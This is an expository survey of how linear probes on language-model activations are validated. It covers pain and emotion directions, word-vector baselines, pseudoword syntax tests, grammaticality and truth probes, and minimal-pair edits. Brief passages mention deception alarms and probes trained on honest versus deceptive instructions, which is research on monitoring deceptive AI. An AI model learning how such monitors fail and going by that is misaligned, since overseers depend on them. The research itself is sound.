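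Testing on left-out sentences guards against a direction that fits only the sentences used to build it. It doesn't test the direction on a new kind of distractor, because building the direction already involved subtracting other fear sentences, other anger sentences and so on. A deception alarm has the same limitation when it is tested on new replies from the chat that set its threshold. The four later sets are a harder test because none of their sentences were used to build the direction.

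Both the S1 and the S2 direction separated pain from the arousal and random sets in every model. The researchers standardised the scores so that the main set had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Pain sentences averaged between +0.7 and +0.9 depending on the model. The main set had equal numbers of pain and control sentences, so its controls averaged between −0.7 and −0.9. Numb sentences averaged between −0.4 and +0.3, below pain but above all the other controls in every model.

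The direction therefore responds somewhat to injury as well as pain. Tagliabue and colleagues call this a minor confound, but it seems more than minor for the models at the top of the range, where painless injuries scored closer to pain than to the other controls. Averaging over all tokens, instead of reading only the last one, moved the numb sentences nearer to the controls. The researchers suggest that, by the last token, the model has not fully processed the denial of pain. That explanation fits poorly, because the average also includes tokens before the denial.

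### Three cosines with fear

Besides comparing scores, Tagliabue and colleagues checked specificity by comparing the pain direction with directions for fear and negative emotion. They built the fear direction by subtracting neutral sentences from fear sentences, and its cosine similarity with the S2 pain direction averaged +0.12. The figure for negative emotion was +0.21. On their own, these numbers look like strong evidence that language models represent pain separately from fear.

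But the pain direction is computed by subtracting the fear sentences, so a low cosine with fear is partly built in. In the two-number example, the pain direction is (0, 1) and the fear direction is (1, 0), so their cosine is 0. If neutral sentences are subtracted for both directions instead, pain becomes (1, 1), fear stays (1, 0), and the cosine is 0.71. Both cases use the same network and the same pain and fear sentences, which are equally distressing.

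In later versions of the paper, Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and give the cosines for 23 of the models under two further constructions.

| Construction | Pain and fear | Pain and negative emotion | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: pain against its controls, fear against neutral | +0.12 | +0.21 | Does the finished pain score rise along the fear direction? |
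| All directions against neutral sentences | +0.58 | +0.77 | How much do painful and frightening sentences have in common, compared with neutral ones? |
| All directions against the pooled controls | +0.08 | +0.14 | Does pain lean towards fear more than towards the controls in general? |

The original figure describes the probe. It is reassuring for anyone who wants to use the score, because moving an activation along the fear direction would change the score little. But it is weak evidence about the network, since it mostly confirms that the subtraction worked.

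The neutral baseline better shows how the network processes the sentences, and with that baseline, pain overlaps heavily with the other negative states. Pain is even closer to negative emotion (+0.77) than fear is (+0.66).

The low values under pooled controls also come partly from the arithmetic. Subtracting the average of all five control categories from each category's average activation leaves five vectors that add up to zero, so no direction can overlap positively with all of them. A cosine of +0.08 with fear means that pain overlaps with fear hardly more than with a typical control, though pain and fear may still have much in common.

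Sadness is a useful comparison because it falls outside the main controls, whose negative-emotion category the researchers filled mainly with anger and disgust. Its cosine with the pain direction was +0.38 under the original recipe. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, rebuilt the direction in Llama-3.1-8B and found cosines of 0.44 for sadness, 0.24 for joy, 0.16 for anger and 0.00 for calm. Joy probably scored higher than anger because the recipe subtracts anger but not joy, rather than because pain is more like joy.

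The cosine between the S1 and S2 pain directions is better evidence for a common pain component. It averaged +0.61, even though each direction is computed by subtracting its own controls and the two sets use different wording. It rises to +0.80 or +0.92 with a shared baseline, but partly because subtracting the same average from two vectors tends to make them more alike.

### The same recipe on word vectors

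In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) asked how many of these results need a language model. A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, which a fairly simple algorithm learns from the words that appear near that word in a large body of text. "Sharp" therefore has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz averaged the word vectors in each sentence of the pain study and ran the recipe on these averages. Averaging ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average.

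The table compares the S2 direction in the language models with its counterpart in three embeddings: GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText.

| Test | 25 language models | Averaged word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, pain against the five main controls | 0.91 to 1.00 | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| AUROC, pain against Random | Separate in every model | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| AUROC, pain against Arousal | Separate in every model | 0.66 to 0.71 |
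| Average score of numb sentences | −0.4 to +0.3 | −0.67 to −0.07 |
| Cosine with fear, original recipe | +0.12 | −0.01 to +0.05 |
| Cosine with fear, neutral baseline | +0.58 | +0.54 to +0.61 |
| Cosine with fear, pooled controls | +0.08 | +0.03 to +0.13 |
| Cosine with sadness, original recipe | +0.38 | +0.10 to +0.19 |

An independent review of the pain study had already tried cruder baselines, such as counting keywords. The best of these reached 0.73 on S2, and the reviewers concluded that the separation was not lexical. Averaged word vectors closed about half of the remaining gap to the language models. They can pick up sentences that contain none of the listed keywords, because they reflect that words like "knife" and "slices" tend to occur with "pain". Whether wording seemed a plausible explanation therefore depended on the strength of the baseline.

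The three cosines with fear are almost the same in both columns. Any pattern in them is already present in the sentences' vocabulary, so they can't show that a language model has organised pain and fear in any special way. The numb result is weaker evidence too, because painless injuries were about as far from pain in the word averages as in the language models, or further, even though averaging words can't detect that a sentence denies the pain. Words such as "numb" and "nothing" may be enough to produce the separation.

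Language models did clearly better than the word vectors on the main controls and seem to have done better on arousal. The size of the difference on arousal is hard to judge because Tagliabue and colleagues report separation in every model but give no AUROCs. The word vectors did worse still on the templated set, S1. Their AUROC there was 0.77 to 0.80 against the main controls, and the S1 direction was close to guessing against both Arousal and Random (0.44 to 0.60). A direction made from word averages seems to separate pain mainly from the kinds of sentence that the recipe subtracted.

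How much this weakens the probe depends on what the probe is meant to detect. If a researcher wants to find sentences that describe pain, the words that go with pain are legitimate evidence, and a simple baseline that uses them well is no objection to the probe. Tagliabue and colleagues have the more ambitious aim of finding a direction that represents pain as something happening now to the model itself. An average of word vectors has no such internal state, yet it passes several of the same tests, so passing them can't establish that a language model has one. Barenholtz concludes only this and does not argue that language models lack internal states.

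### Emotions in stories that never name them

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) controlled for wording in a different way. They built a direction for each of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They told the writer not to use the emotion's name or any direct synonym, so that the direction would capture the concept rather than the word.

Barenholtz tested whether this ban removes the lexical explanation. The original stories are not public, so he used a replication in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote stories under the same instructions for twelve emotions and 100 topics. The replication discarded texts that broke the rules, almost always by naming the emotion, which left 709 stories. He built directions from word averages on three quarters of the topics and tested them on the 188 stories about the remaining topics.

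Each emotion's direction separated its stories from the others with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the embedding. When Barenholtz assigned each story to its highest-scoring emotion, 41 to 51 per cent of the assignments were right, compared with 8.3 per cent for random guessing. He then built each direction using only the vector of the emotion's name. These directions still reached an average AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80 on stories in which the name never appears.

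The ban removes a word but leaves the words that usually surround it. One story for "desperate" in the original study is about a man who faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife, and such details often occur near "desperate" in other texts. Surrounding words also helped identify emotions in Reddit comments, which were not written under a ban. On comments labelled with 27 emotions, word averages reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.82, and removing every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUROCs by only about 0.01.

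Because the stories are a replication, these figures can't be compared with Claude's own results to measure how much the language model adds. But they show that banning the target's name is a weak control. Barenholtz sees better evidence in another part of the original study, where one quantity in a scenario varies while the wording stays nearly constant. Averaged word vectors are of little use on such inputs.

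### Harm to the model and suffering in the user

In the latest version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues ran the recipe on word vectors and got AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88 on S2, in line with Barenholtz's results. They reply that separating two groups of sentences is the easy part, and that word vectors don't reproduce other properties of the pain direction.

The S1 and S2 directions had a cosine of +0.61 in the language models but only +0.14 to +0.30 in the word vectors. A template and free prose therefore produce much more similar directions in a language model, which would be surprising if each direction only summed up the vocabulary of its own sentences.

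The other is a gap between harm to the model and suffering in the user. The researchers wrote 420 short conversations: 220 in which the user insults, rejects, threatens or otherwise mistreats the model, 100 in which the user describes grief, abuse, physical pain or another ordeal, and 100 neutral ones. They read the activation just before the model replies and averaged the standardised scores of the two pain directions. Harm to the model averaged +0.43, user suffering −0.60 and neutral conversation −0.35. On fear and negative-emotion directions, user suffering scored higher than harm to the model. In the word vectors, the gap between harm to the model and user suffering was between −0.44 and +0.30, compared with +1.03 in the language models.

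This is good evidence that averaged words don't explain everything about the direction. But the test doesn't support the stronger conclusion of Tagliabue and colleagues, that statistical correlations between words alone cannot account for these properties. Averaged static vectors capture such correlations poorly, and Barenholtz presents them as a lower bound. A network that has learned how hostile messages differ from sad ones, in word order and context as well as vocabulary, might produce the gap without any pain-like state. The researchers also have evidence from steering, where adding the direction to a running model changes what it writes and chooses. Word vectors offer no baseline for that effect on behaviour.

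Conversations with users in physical pain, such as from a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone, averaged −1.43, the lowest of all 21 categories and below casual chat. A detector of pain in text should have scored them high. The researchers count the low score as consistent with a detector of the model's own pain. But word vectors also ranked this category between 16th and last, so vocabulary may explain part of the low score.

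The two groups of conversations differ in more than who suffers, and Tagliabue and colleagues built matched controls for two of the other differences. Hostile messages address the model as "you", so they wrote sixty kind messages that do the same. These averaged −0.03, about two fifths of the way from neutral conversation to hostile messages, so that much of the rise occurs without any harm. They also rewrote sixty hostile messages so that the user insulted themselves instead of the model, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". This lowered the score by about 0.45, which removed roughly half of its rise above neutral. The other half remained although nobody was attacking the model. Some of the drop may have come from the user now sounding distressed, which lowers the score in any case.

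Ferrara tested the same question with twenty insults and threats, each presented in turn as aimed at the assistant, a coworker and the user. He compared each version with neutral requests in the same framing. In the late layers where the researchers had extracted the pain direction, harm to the assistant raised the score in all three models he tested, but harm to the coworker or the user raised it more. Tagliabue told him that the original comparison used middle layers, so he rebuilt the direction at every layer. Harm to the assistant then scored clearly highest in 15 of 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, 6 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 3 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The exact counts are weak evidence because he used only one framing per target, but they contradict a general claim that the direction responds more to harm to the model than to harm to others.

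The direction did better when Ferrara changed only the grammatical person. First-person pain sentences scored about twice as far above their controls as third-person ones, and the score separated the two kinds of pain sentence with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.86. Part of this could come from the pronoun itself, so he ran the same comparison on the control sentences and got only 0.58 to 0.63. Tagliabue and colleagues found a similar drop for third-person pain in all 25 language models, but mostly not in averaged word vectors. The language models therefore distinguish whose pain a sentence describes.

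That still leaves open whether the score concerns the model. When Tagliabue and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the assistant was hostile and the user was about to reply, most of the gap remained. There was also still a gap when they gave the model other identities, including Marie Curie and a talking teapot. They consider it possible that the direction tracks whoever speaks next. Because the activation is read just before a reply, the score might also reflect what the reply will contain, such as an apology after an accusation or sympathy after news of a migraine. The S2 direction promotes words including "shame" and "guilt", which would fit an apology. A matched control would call for an apology without any hostility, for example a polite message pointing out a serious mistake.

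## Nonsense words, absurd sentences and invented facts

Averaged word vectors did well on the pain sentences because words such as "knife" indicate the category. Researchers can remove that kind of cue by replacing the words with invented ones, and a good probe still works if the property it targets remains. They also use invented words to write statements that have no truth value, which a good probe classifies as neither true nor false.

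| Input | Example | What happens to the target | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoword sentence | "The blorf strins plave drungs" | The sentence keeps its structure | The same parse as with real words |
| Absurd sentence | "The lamp forgives the rivers" | The sentence is still grammatical | "Grammatical" |
| Invented fact | "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" | There is no fact of the matter | Neither "true" nor "false" |

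The main objection to such controls is that invented words are unfamiliar as well as meaningless. "Staakess" and "drungs" probably never appeared in a network's training data, so a changed score may reflect only their unfamiliarity.

### Pseudowords and syntax probes

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky offered "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" as a sentence that is grammatical but makes no sense. Ordinary text rarely separates grammar from sense this clearly. Anyone who knows that teachers read and that letters can be long can guess which words belong together in "The teacher reads long letters" without knowing any grammar.

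Around 2019, researchers began to train probes that recover a sentence's grammatical structure from a language model's activations, and others cited the results as evidence that the models had learned syntax. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) objected that these probes might be using word meanings.

A parse links each word to the word it depends on. In the example, it links "The" to "teacher", "teacher" and "letters" to "reads", and "long" to "letters". The syntactic distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "teacher" and "letters" are 2 apart, and "The" and "long" are 4 apart. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested two probes that learn these distances. The structural probe predicts the distance between each pair of words, and its score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual distances. The perceptron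 probe learns distances for which the shortest tree connecting all the words matches the parse, and its score is the percentage of links it gets right.

They trained both probes on 9,444 ordinary sentences, using activations from the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, three language models from 2018 and 2019. For the test, they took 1,398 other sentences with known parses and replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pseudowords, which look like English words but mean nothing. They made a replacement wherever they had a pseudoword of the same grammatical form, such as a plural noun, and kept words like "the". They called the new sentences Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. "The teacher reads long letters" might become "The blorf strins plave drungs". The parse doesn't change, so a probe that relies only on syntax should score as well as before.

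Word order alone predicts many of the links in this task. Linking each word to the next gets three of the four links in the example right. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used this rule as a baseline, along with a rule that picks the most common links for each sentence length. Both rules ignore the words, so they score the same on ordinary and Jabberwocky sentences. They also trained baseline probes on vectors that represent only a word and its position in the sentence.

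All the probes did worse on Jabberwocky. The perceptron probe lost an average of 15.4 percentage points across the three models but stayed ahead of the baselines. With BERT, it still led static word vectors with positions by 20.4 points. The structural probe's margins were much smaller. Its lead over the common-links rule shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 for BERT and from 0.074 to 0.017 for RoBERTa. For GPT-2, the structural probe's correlation fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 from linking neighbouring words.

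So part of the score on ordinary text came from the particular words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell infer that the probes use meaning, but they do not conclude that the models lack syntax. They say that judging the models would require training the probes on Jabberwocky as well, and they had too few pseudowords to do that. Even a perfect score would not have proved much, because the task is a simplified kind of parsing. Five words can form only 125 trees if the links have no direction or label, compared with just over a billion if each link has a direction and one of 36 grammatical labels.

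Replacing a word with a pseudoword can hide its grammatical role as well as its meaning. Knowing that "teacher" is a noun helps with the parse, but "blorf" could be a noun or a verb. The 1,361 pseudoword forms filled 2,377 combinations of form and grammatical role, so the form alone often didn't determine the role. Some of the 15.4 points may therefore come from losing grammatical information about individual words rather than their meaning.

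Unfamiliarity could account for another part. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually keeps a common word whole and breaks a rare one into pieces. When it split a word, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell gave the probe only the activation of the first piece. This matters most for GPT-2, which processes text from left to right. If the tokenizer splits "drungs" into "dr" and "ungs", the activation at "dr" contains nothing about the plural ending. In BERT and RoBERTa, information flows in both directions, so the activation of the first piece can reflect the rest of the word. That may be one reason GPT-2 did worst, and it is unrelated to whether the probe relies on meaning.

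A fairer test of reliance on meaning would fill the same sentences with random real words of the right form, as in "The bottle reads green taxes". The words would be familiar and their grammatical roles mostly clear, but the sentences would make no sense.

### Absurd sentences in ordinary words

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on grammaticality probes in 25 pretrained models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Each probe was the difference in mean activation between 1,600 grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, measured in the last layer at the final punctuation mark.

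Li and Kim worried that such a probe might detect general oddness, since an ungrammatical sentence is one kind of odd sentence. They used the SCaMP benchmark, which has a plausible and an implausible version of each dataset. In the implausible version, every sentence pairs a verb with something that cannot sensibly go with it, as in the grammatical "The lamp forgives the rivers" and the ungrammatical "The lamp forgive the rivers". They fitted the probes on plausible sentences and tested them on both versions. A probe that detected oddness would do well on the plausible version, where only the ungrammatical sentences are odd, but it should drop to guessing on the implausible version, where every sentence is odd.

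The probes' mean accuracy fell by only 1.06 percentage points. The change in individual models ranged from a gain of 0.57 points to a loss of 4.34. Li and Kim counted a probe as successful when it beat probes fitted on shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least 5 points. On average, 90.2 per cent of the probes that succeeded on a plausible dataset also succeeded on its implausible counterpart.

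These probes were not very accurate to begin with, so a small drop in accuracy can be a large share of their margin over guessing. In five of the strongest models, mean accuracy on English was about 67 per cent, only 17 points above guessing. A loss of 1.06 points would remove about 6 per cent of that margin, but a loss of 4.34 points would remove a quarter.

The test is also weaker against oddness that comes in degrees. Suppose a probe's score is the number of things wrong with a sentence. A plausible grammatical sentence scores 0, one with a single fault scores 1, and one that is both absurd and ungrammatical scores 2. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe classifies the plausible sentences perfectly but labels every absurd one ungrammatical, so its accuracy on the absurd set is 50 per cent, as Li and Kim predict. With a cut-off at 1.5, it would classify the absurd set perfectly. Li and Kim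 subtract an average activation before they apply a probe. If that average were taken over the absurd sentences alone, it would shift the cut-off in this way, and a probe that detects only oddness would pass the test.

Two other experiments by Li and Kim suggest that grammar probes don't mostly measure accumulated oddness. If they did, probes for plausibility should transfer to grammar. Li and Kim fitted probes on 26 datasets about other properties of sentences, including plausibility, truth and how easily a reader can picture the content. Only 11.5 per cent of these probes succeeded on grammar, compared with 55.9 per cent of probes fitted on one grammatical phenomenon and tested on others. In the second experiment, they averaged the 26 probe directions and removed the component along that average from each grammar direction. The grammar probes performed almost as well as before. Performance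 collapsed when they instead removed the component along the average of 26 other grammar directions, which shows that the method can remove a signal when there is one.

Li and Kim also tested whether the probes detect how probable a sentence is, a concern close to the unfamiliarity objection. Models give most grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones, so a probe could learn probability instead of grammar. Li and Kim reversed this relation in the data used to fit the probes, drawing the grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that learned probability from these data would get most test sentences wrong. Accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model, so these probes depend little on whether a sentence looks familiar as a whole.

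Probes lost 15.4 points on Jabberwocky and 1.06 on absurd sentences, as one would expect if much of the Jabberwocky loss came from strange words. But the two studies used different models, probes and targets, and recovering a whole parse may depend more on meaning than judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Li and Kim plan to run their probes on pseudowords, which would allow a comparison on the same target.

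### Statements about places that do not exist

Nonsense statements can serve as a null category for a truth probe. They are neither true nor false as far as the model can tell, so the probe should not label them as either. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) defines these categories by what the model learned from training. A statement is true for the model if that knowledge gives enough support for it, false if it gives enough support for its negation, and neither if it gives too little support for both. These labels can differ from the facts. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but it would be neither for a model that never came across Bissau.

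Nobody outside the companies that build them knows exactly what most models were trained on, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented things that could not have been in any model's training data. They wrote 22,655 statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, about half of them negated. About 6,250 concern invented things, such as "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia" and "Kharter is not a synonym of a greging".

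A program made the names by counting how often groups of letters follow one another in real names and stringing letters together with the same frequencies. From its 500 city names, the researchers discarded those in a geographical database, which left 310, and then those for which a web search found a city whose name differed by one or two letters, which left 219. They checked the names of medicines and diseases in much the same way. At least one name close to a real one remained, since "candigemia" is one letter away from candidemia, a real infection of the blood. A model might treat it as a misspelling and draw on quite a lot of information about the real disease.

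An ordinary two-way probe cannot respond correctly to such statements, because it has one direction and one cut-off, and every score falls on one side or the other. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore used conformal prediction to let the two-way probes abstain. They used a separate set of true and false statements to set a minimum score for "true" and a maximum score for "false", so that the correct label qualifies at least 90 per cent of the time. If a score qualifies for neither label, or for both, the statement counts as "neither".

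On Llama-3-8B, a difference-in-means probe separated true from false statements about cities well, but it also gave most statements about invented cities scores well within the range of true or false statements. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two numbers, with true statements at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0.9, 2). The true and false statements used to train the probe differ only in the first number, so the probe ignores the second, which would distinguish invented statements from both. It therefore gives an invented statement a score of 0.9, close to the score of 1 for a true one.

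Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that the two-way probe follows spurious proxies instead of truth, but its labels for statements about invented cities could also be sensible guesses about probability, which should be checked first. If someone pairs an unknown city with a random country, the pairing is very likely wrong, so a well-informed guesser would call the statement false and its negation true. Counting the probe's labels separately for affirmative and negated statements would show whether they follow this pattern.

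The researchers used unfinished sentences as another null category. "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" is neither true nor false until its last word, yet the two-way probe confidently classified several such sentences as true or false before they were complete. These sentences contain only ordinary words, so strange names cannot be the only source of the probe's errors. However, the researchers had trained the probe only on final tokens, not on activations from the middle of a sentence.

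### A probe with a third class

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe has three directions. One separates true statements from everything else, one separates false statements from everything else, and one does the same for "neither". They fit each direction in three steps:

1. A classifier learns from whole statements, on the assumption that at least one token in a positive statement carries the signal and most do not.
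2. The researchers use its scores to pick out the tokens that carry the signal most strongly, accepting only tokens from the part that settles the matter, such as "Japan".
3. They train an ordinary linear classifier on single tokens, with the chosen ones as positive examples and all others as negative.

The three scores, each rescaled to a value *z*, then become probabilities:

*p*(neither) = exp(*z*ₙ) / [exp(*z*ₜ) + exp(*z*_f) + exp(*z*ₙ)]

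The formulas for "true" and "false" each have their own term in the numerator. If the values are −1 for true, 0 for false and 2 for neither, the probabilities are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84.

The researchers compared the methods on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for always choosing the right one of the three labels and about 0 for guessing. The table gives averages over the models, with each probe at its best layer.

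| Method | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Two-way difference in means, with abstention | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Three-way probe | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The figures here cover every statement. The three-way probe can also abstain, which raises its scores further, but those scores exclude the statements it abstains on.

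The comparison is uneven because only the three-way probe was trained on invented statements. Those examples seem to account for most of the difference, since a simpler three-way classifier that uses only the last token also did far better than the two-way probes. The full method outperformed that classifier in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, but usually by a much smaller margin.

Repeated names also make the test easier than it looks. There are 876 affirmative statements about invented cities but only 219 city names, so each name occurs about four times. The researchers kept any city-country pair from appearing in both the training and test data, but the same city name can still appear in both. The probe could score well by remembering that "Staakess" belongs to the "neither" class.

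Tests on a different dataset rule that out. A probe trained on word meanings scored 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on medicines. One trained on medicines scored 0.82 on cities and 0.70 on word meanings, and one trained on cities scored 0.62 and 0.63 on the other two. These scores are slightly inflated because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report the best layer for each test, but the probes clearly learned something that the datasets share.

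They also claim that models do not represent true and false as opposites. If models did, the researchers argue, the "true" and "false" directions would have a cosine of −1, but the measured cosines are less negative. This argument has the same flaw as the one based on the low cosine between pain and fear, because the way the directions are computed produces part of the result. If true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, −1), then true and false are exact opposites. Subtracting the average of the other two classes from each gives (1.5, 0.5) for "true" and (−1.5, 0.5) for "false". Their cosine is −0.8, because both directions also point away from the invented statements.

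The steering results are also inconclusive. When the researchers pushed activations along the "true" direction, the probability of the correct answer changed more than that of a random one, with a standardised effect of 0.44. The effect was only 0.16 for the plain difference in means, but it was 0.41 for an earlier probe that separates truth from negation and has no third class. A third class is therefore not necessary for finding a direction that affects the output.

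### Unknown names or unknown facts

Every "neither" statement in these data contains invented names, and no true or false statement does. A direction that detects unknown names would therefore score very well, whether or not the network represents truth values. Transfer between the three datasets doesn't rule this out, because the same kind of program invented the names in all of them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad concede that their "neither" statements only stand in for facts a model does not know, and they suggest using real events from after a model's training.

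A model can know the names in a statement without knowing whether the statement is true, and the reverse is also possible. "The mayor of Riga owns two bicycles" consists of familiar words, but a model is unlikely to know whether it is true. A correct probe should report "neither" here, while a detector of unknown names should not. A prompt could also state that Staakess is a city in Marbate and then repeat the claim. The model would then have support for the statement, even though the names would be just as unfamiliar.

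Fiction can also separate the two. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) collected statements such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, and "Snozzberry is a type of berry", from Roald Dahl. Models have probably read about both many times. Dies and colleagues label the statements "neither" because Bikini Bottom and snozzberries do not exist, although a model has plenty of support for the claim about Bikini Bottom and might count it as true under Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's definition. For comparison, they used the earlier invented statements and a new set whose made-up names imitate the letter patterns of the fictional ones, in case the fictional names merely look different.

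They ran two experiments on 21 models. In the first, they put 100 statements of one kind into a prompt and then asked whether a real fact was correct. They measured how often a model stopped calling a fact true when the statements were added. For facts about cities, the median rate was 51 to 53 per cent after invented statements and 27 per cent after fictional ones. For word meanings, it was 49 to 67 per cent after invented statements and 34 per cent after fictional ones. Unfamiliar material therefore changes a model's answers more often than familiar material that is equally unreal. This gives some support to the objection that the pseudowords in Jabberwocky sentences may disturb how a network processes the ordinary words around them.

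In the second experiment, Dies and colleagues relabelled one group of unreal statements as true, retrained the probe and counted how many real truths lost their "true" label. As a placebo, they did the same with random vectors that had the same average and spread as real activations. The table gives the percentage of real truths that lost the label, with counts pooled over all 21 models.

| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
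|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, imitating real names | 0.8 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Invented, imitating fictional names | 0.9 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Familiar fiction | 2.2 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Random vectors | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

The table gives little support for Dies and colleagues' view that the probe results are broadly in line with the prompting results. Invented statements had a larger effect than fiction for medicines, a smaller one for cities and nearly the same one for word meanings. Random vectors, which have no meaning, had about as large an effect as either. The retrained probe's boundary around real truths hardly moves whichever group is added to the "true" side, and familiarity has no consistent effect on it.

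Results from a plain difference-in-means probe support the objection more. In all three domains, relabelling invented statements made more real truths lose their label than relabelling fiction did. For word meanings, 20 per cent lost it with names that imitate fiction and 12 per cent with fiction itself, although the two groups were almost the same size. Relabelling a group pulls the average of the "true" class towards it, so the larger effect suggests that invented words lie further from real truths than familiar fiction does. The evidence is shaky, because with this probe even relabelling random vectors made 79 per cent of real truths lose their label, and Dies and colleagues attribute the probe's instability to the method.

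Neither version of the experiment measures how a probe trained to recognise invented statements responds to fiction, because Dies and colleagues scored only real truths. The "neither" direction should not respond to Bikini Bottom if it detects unknown names, but should flag it as readily as Staakess if it detects the lack of a real-world truth value. Even that result would need careful interpretation, since many of the fictional cities are in real places such as the Pacific Ocean or Rhode Island, and a probe might respond to the real place in the sentence.

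## Minimal pairs and placebo edits

Statements about Bikini Bottom and about Staakess differ in more than familiarity, as do almost any two sets of texts. A researcher can avoid most unintended differences by changing one property of a single text. The original and the edited version form a minimal pair. Features they share, such as the topic or the writer's spelling, can't explain a difference between their scores.

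### Four edits of one review

A researcher who suspects that a probe responds to a particular nuisance attribute can edit the text to change only the target, only the nuisance, both, or neither. The placebo edit rewords the text without changing either property.

The table uses invented scores for the earlier example of a probe for praise of the service, with praise of the food as the suspected nuisance. The review reads "The waiter was friendly and quick. The soup was cold", and a probe that mixes the two properties gives it a score of 6.0. Reviews that praise the service score 4 points higher on average than reviews that fault it. Dividing each change in score by this class gap makes probes with different scales comparable.

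| Edit | Edited review | Probe for service | Probe for food | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | The waiter was rude and slow. The soup was cold. | Falls | No change | 2.0, a change of −1.00 |
| Nuisance only | The waiter was friendly and quick. The soup was delicious. | No change | Rises | 8.0, a change of +0.50 |
| Both | The waiter was rude and slow. The soup was delicious. | Falls | Rises | 4.0, a change of −0.50 |
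| Neither | The server was friendly and quick. The soup was cold. | No change | No change | 6.2, a change of +0.05 |

The mixed probe responds to the target-only edit exactly as a good probe would, so a researcher who ran only that edit would see no problem. The nuisance-only edit shows that the probe also responds to the nuisance. The placebo edit, a harmless change of wording, moves the score by about 0.05, which is too little to account for a shift of 0.50.

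Changing both properties tests whether the two effects add up, as they do here (−1.00 + 0.50 = −0.50). They would not add up for a probe that detected mixed reviews. The original review is mixed because it praises one thing and faults another. Either single edit makes it one-sided, but making both edits leaves it mixed, so that probe's output would shift equally under each single edit and stay the same when both are made.

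Researchers also use minimal pairs as training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the honest and deceptive instructions of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues this way. A probe trained on such pairs may simply detect the changed instruction, so it still needs testing on other kinds of edits.

### Equally accurate probes with unequal sensitivity

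Klein tested many probes in two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, with nuisance-only and placebo edits. Each of the four settings had one target and one named nuisance. The edits for restaurant reviews came from an earlier dataset, for which crowd workers had written them. The language model gpt-oss-120b wrote the others. In biographies of surgeons and nurses, it swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name. In product reviews, it added or removed either a negation ("doesn't work" became "fails") or a reference to the writer ("Would recommend" became "I would recommend"). The placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms.

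Two judge models then compared the versions without being told which was the edit or which property it was supposed to change. Klein kept a nuisance edit only if both judges reported no change in the target, no other major change in meaning and no loss of fluency. The nuisance also had to have changed. Klein checked this with the judges for restaurants and biographies, and with a word list for product reviews.

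For each setting and model, Klein trained 70 standard probes, using three methods at seven depths of the network. The training data varied in how often the nuisance accompanied the target. At 50 per cent the two were unrelated, and at 90 per cent nearly every review that praised the service also praised the food.

The measure of sensitivity is the class-gap calculation from the example, averaged over many edits:

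sensitivity = (mean change in score under nuisance-only edits) / (mean score gap between the target classes)

Some edits add the nuisance value that accompanied the target in training, and others remove it. Klein reverses the sign of the change for removals so that the two kinds of edit don't cancel in the average. Changes of +0.3 for one review and −0.3 for another would still average to zero, so Klein also reports the average absolute change.

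The table gives the sensitivities after training with the 90 per cent correlation. It covers only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, which was between 0.966 and 0.998.

| Target | Nuisance | Edits kept | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise of the service | Praise of the food | 86 of 210 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,451 of 1,561 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
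| Negative product review | First person | 736 of 1,083 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 834 of 1,427 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |

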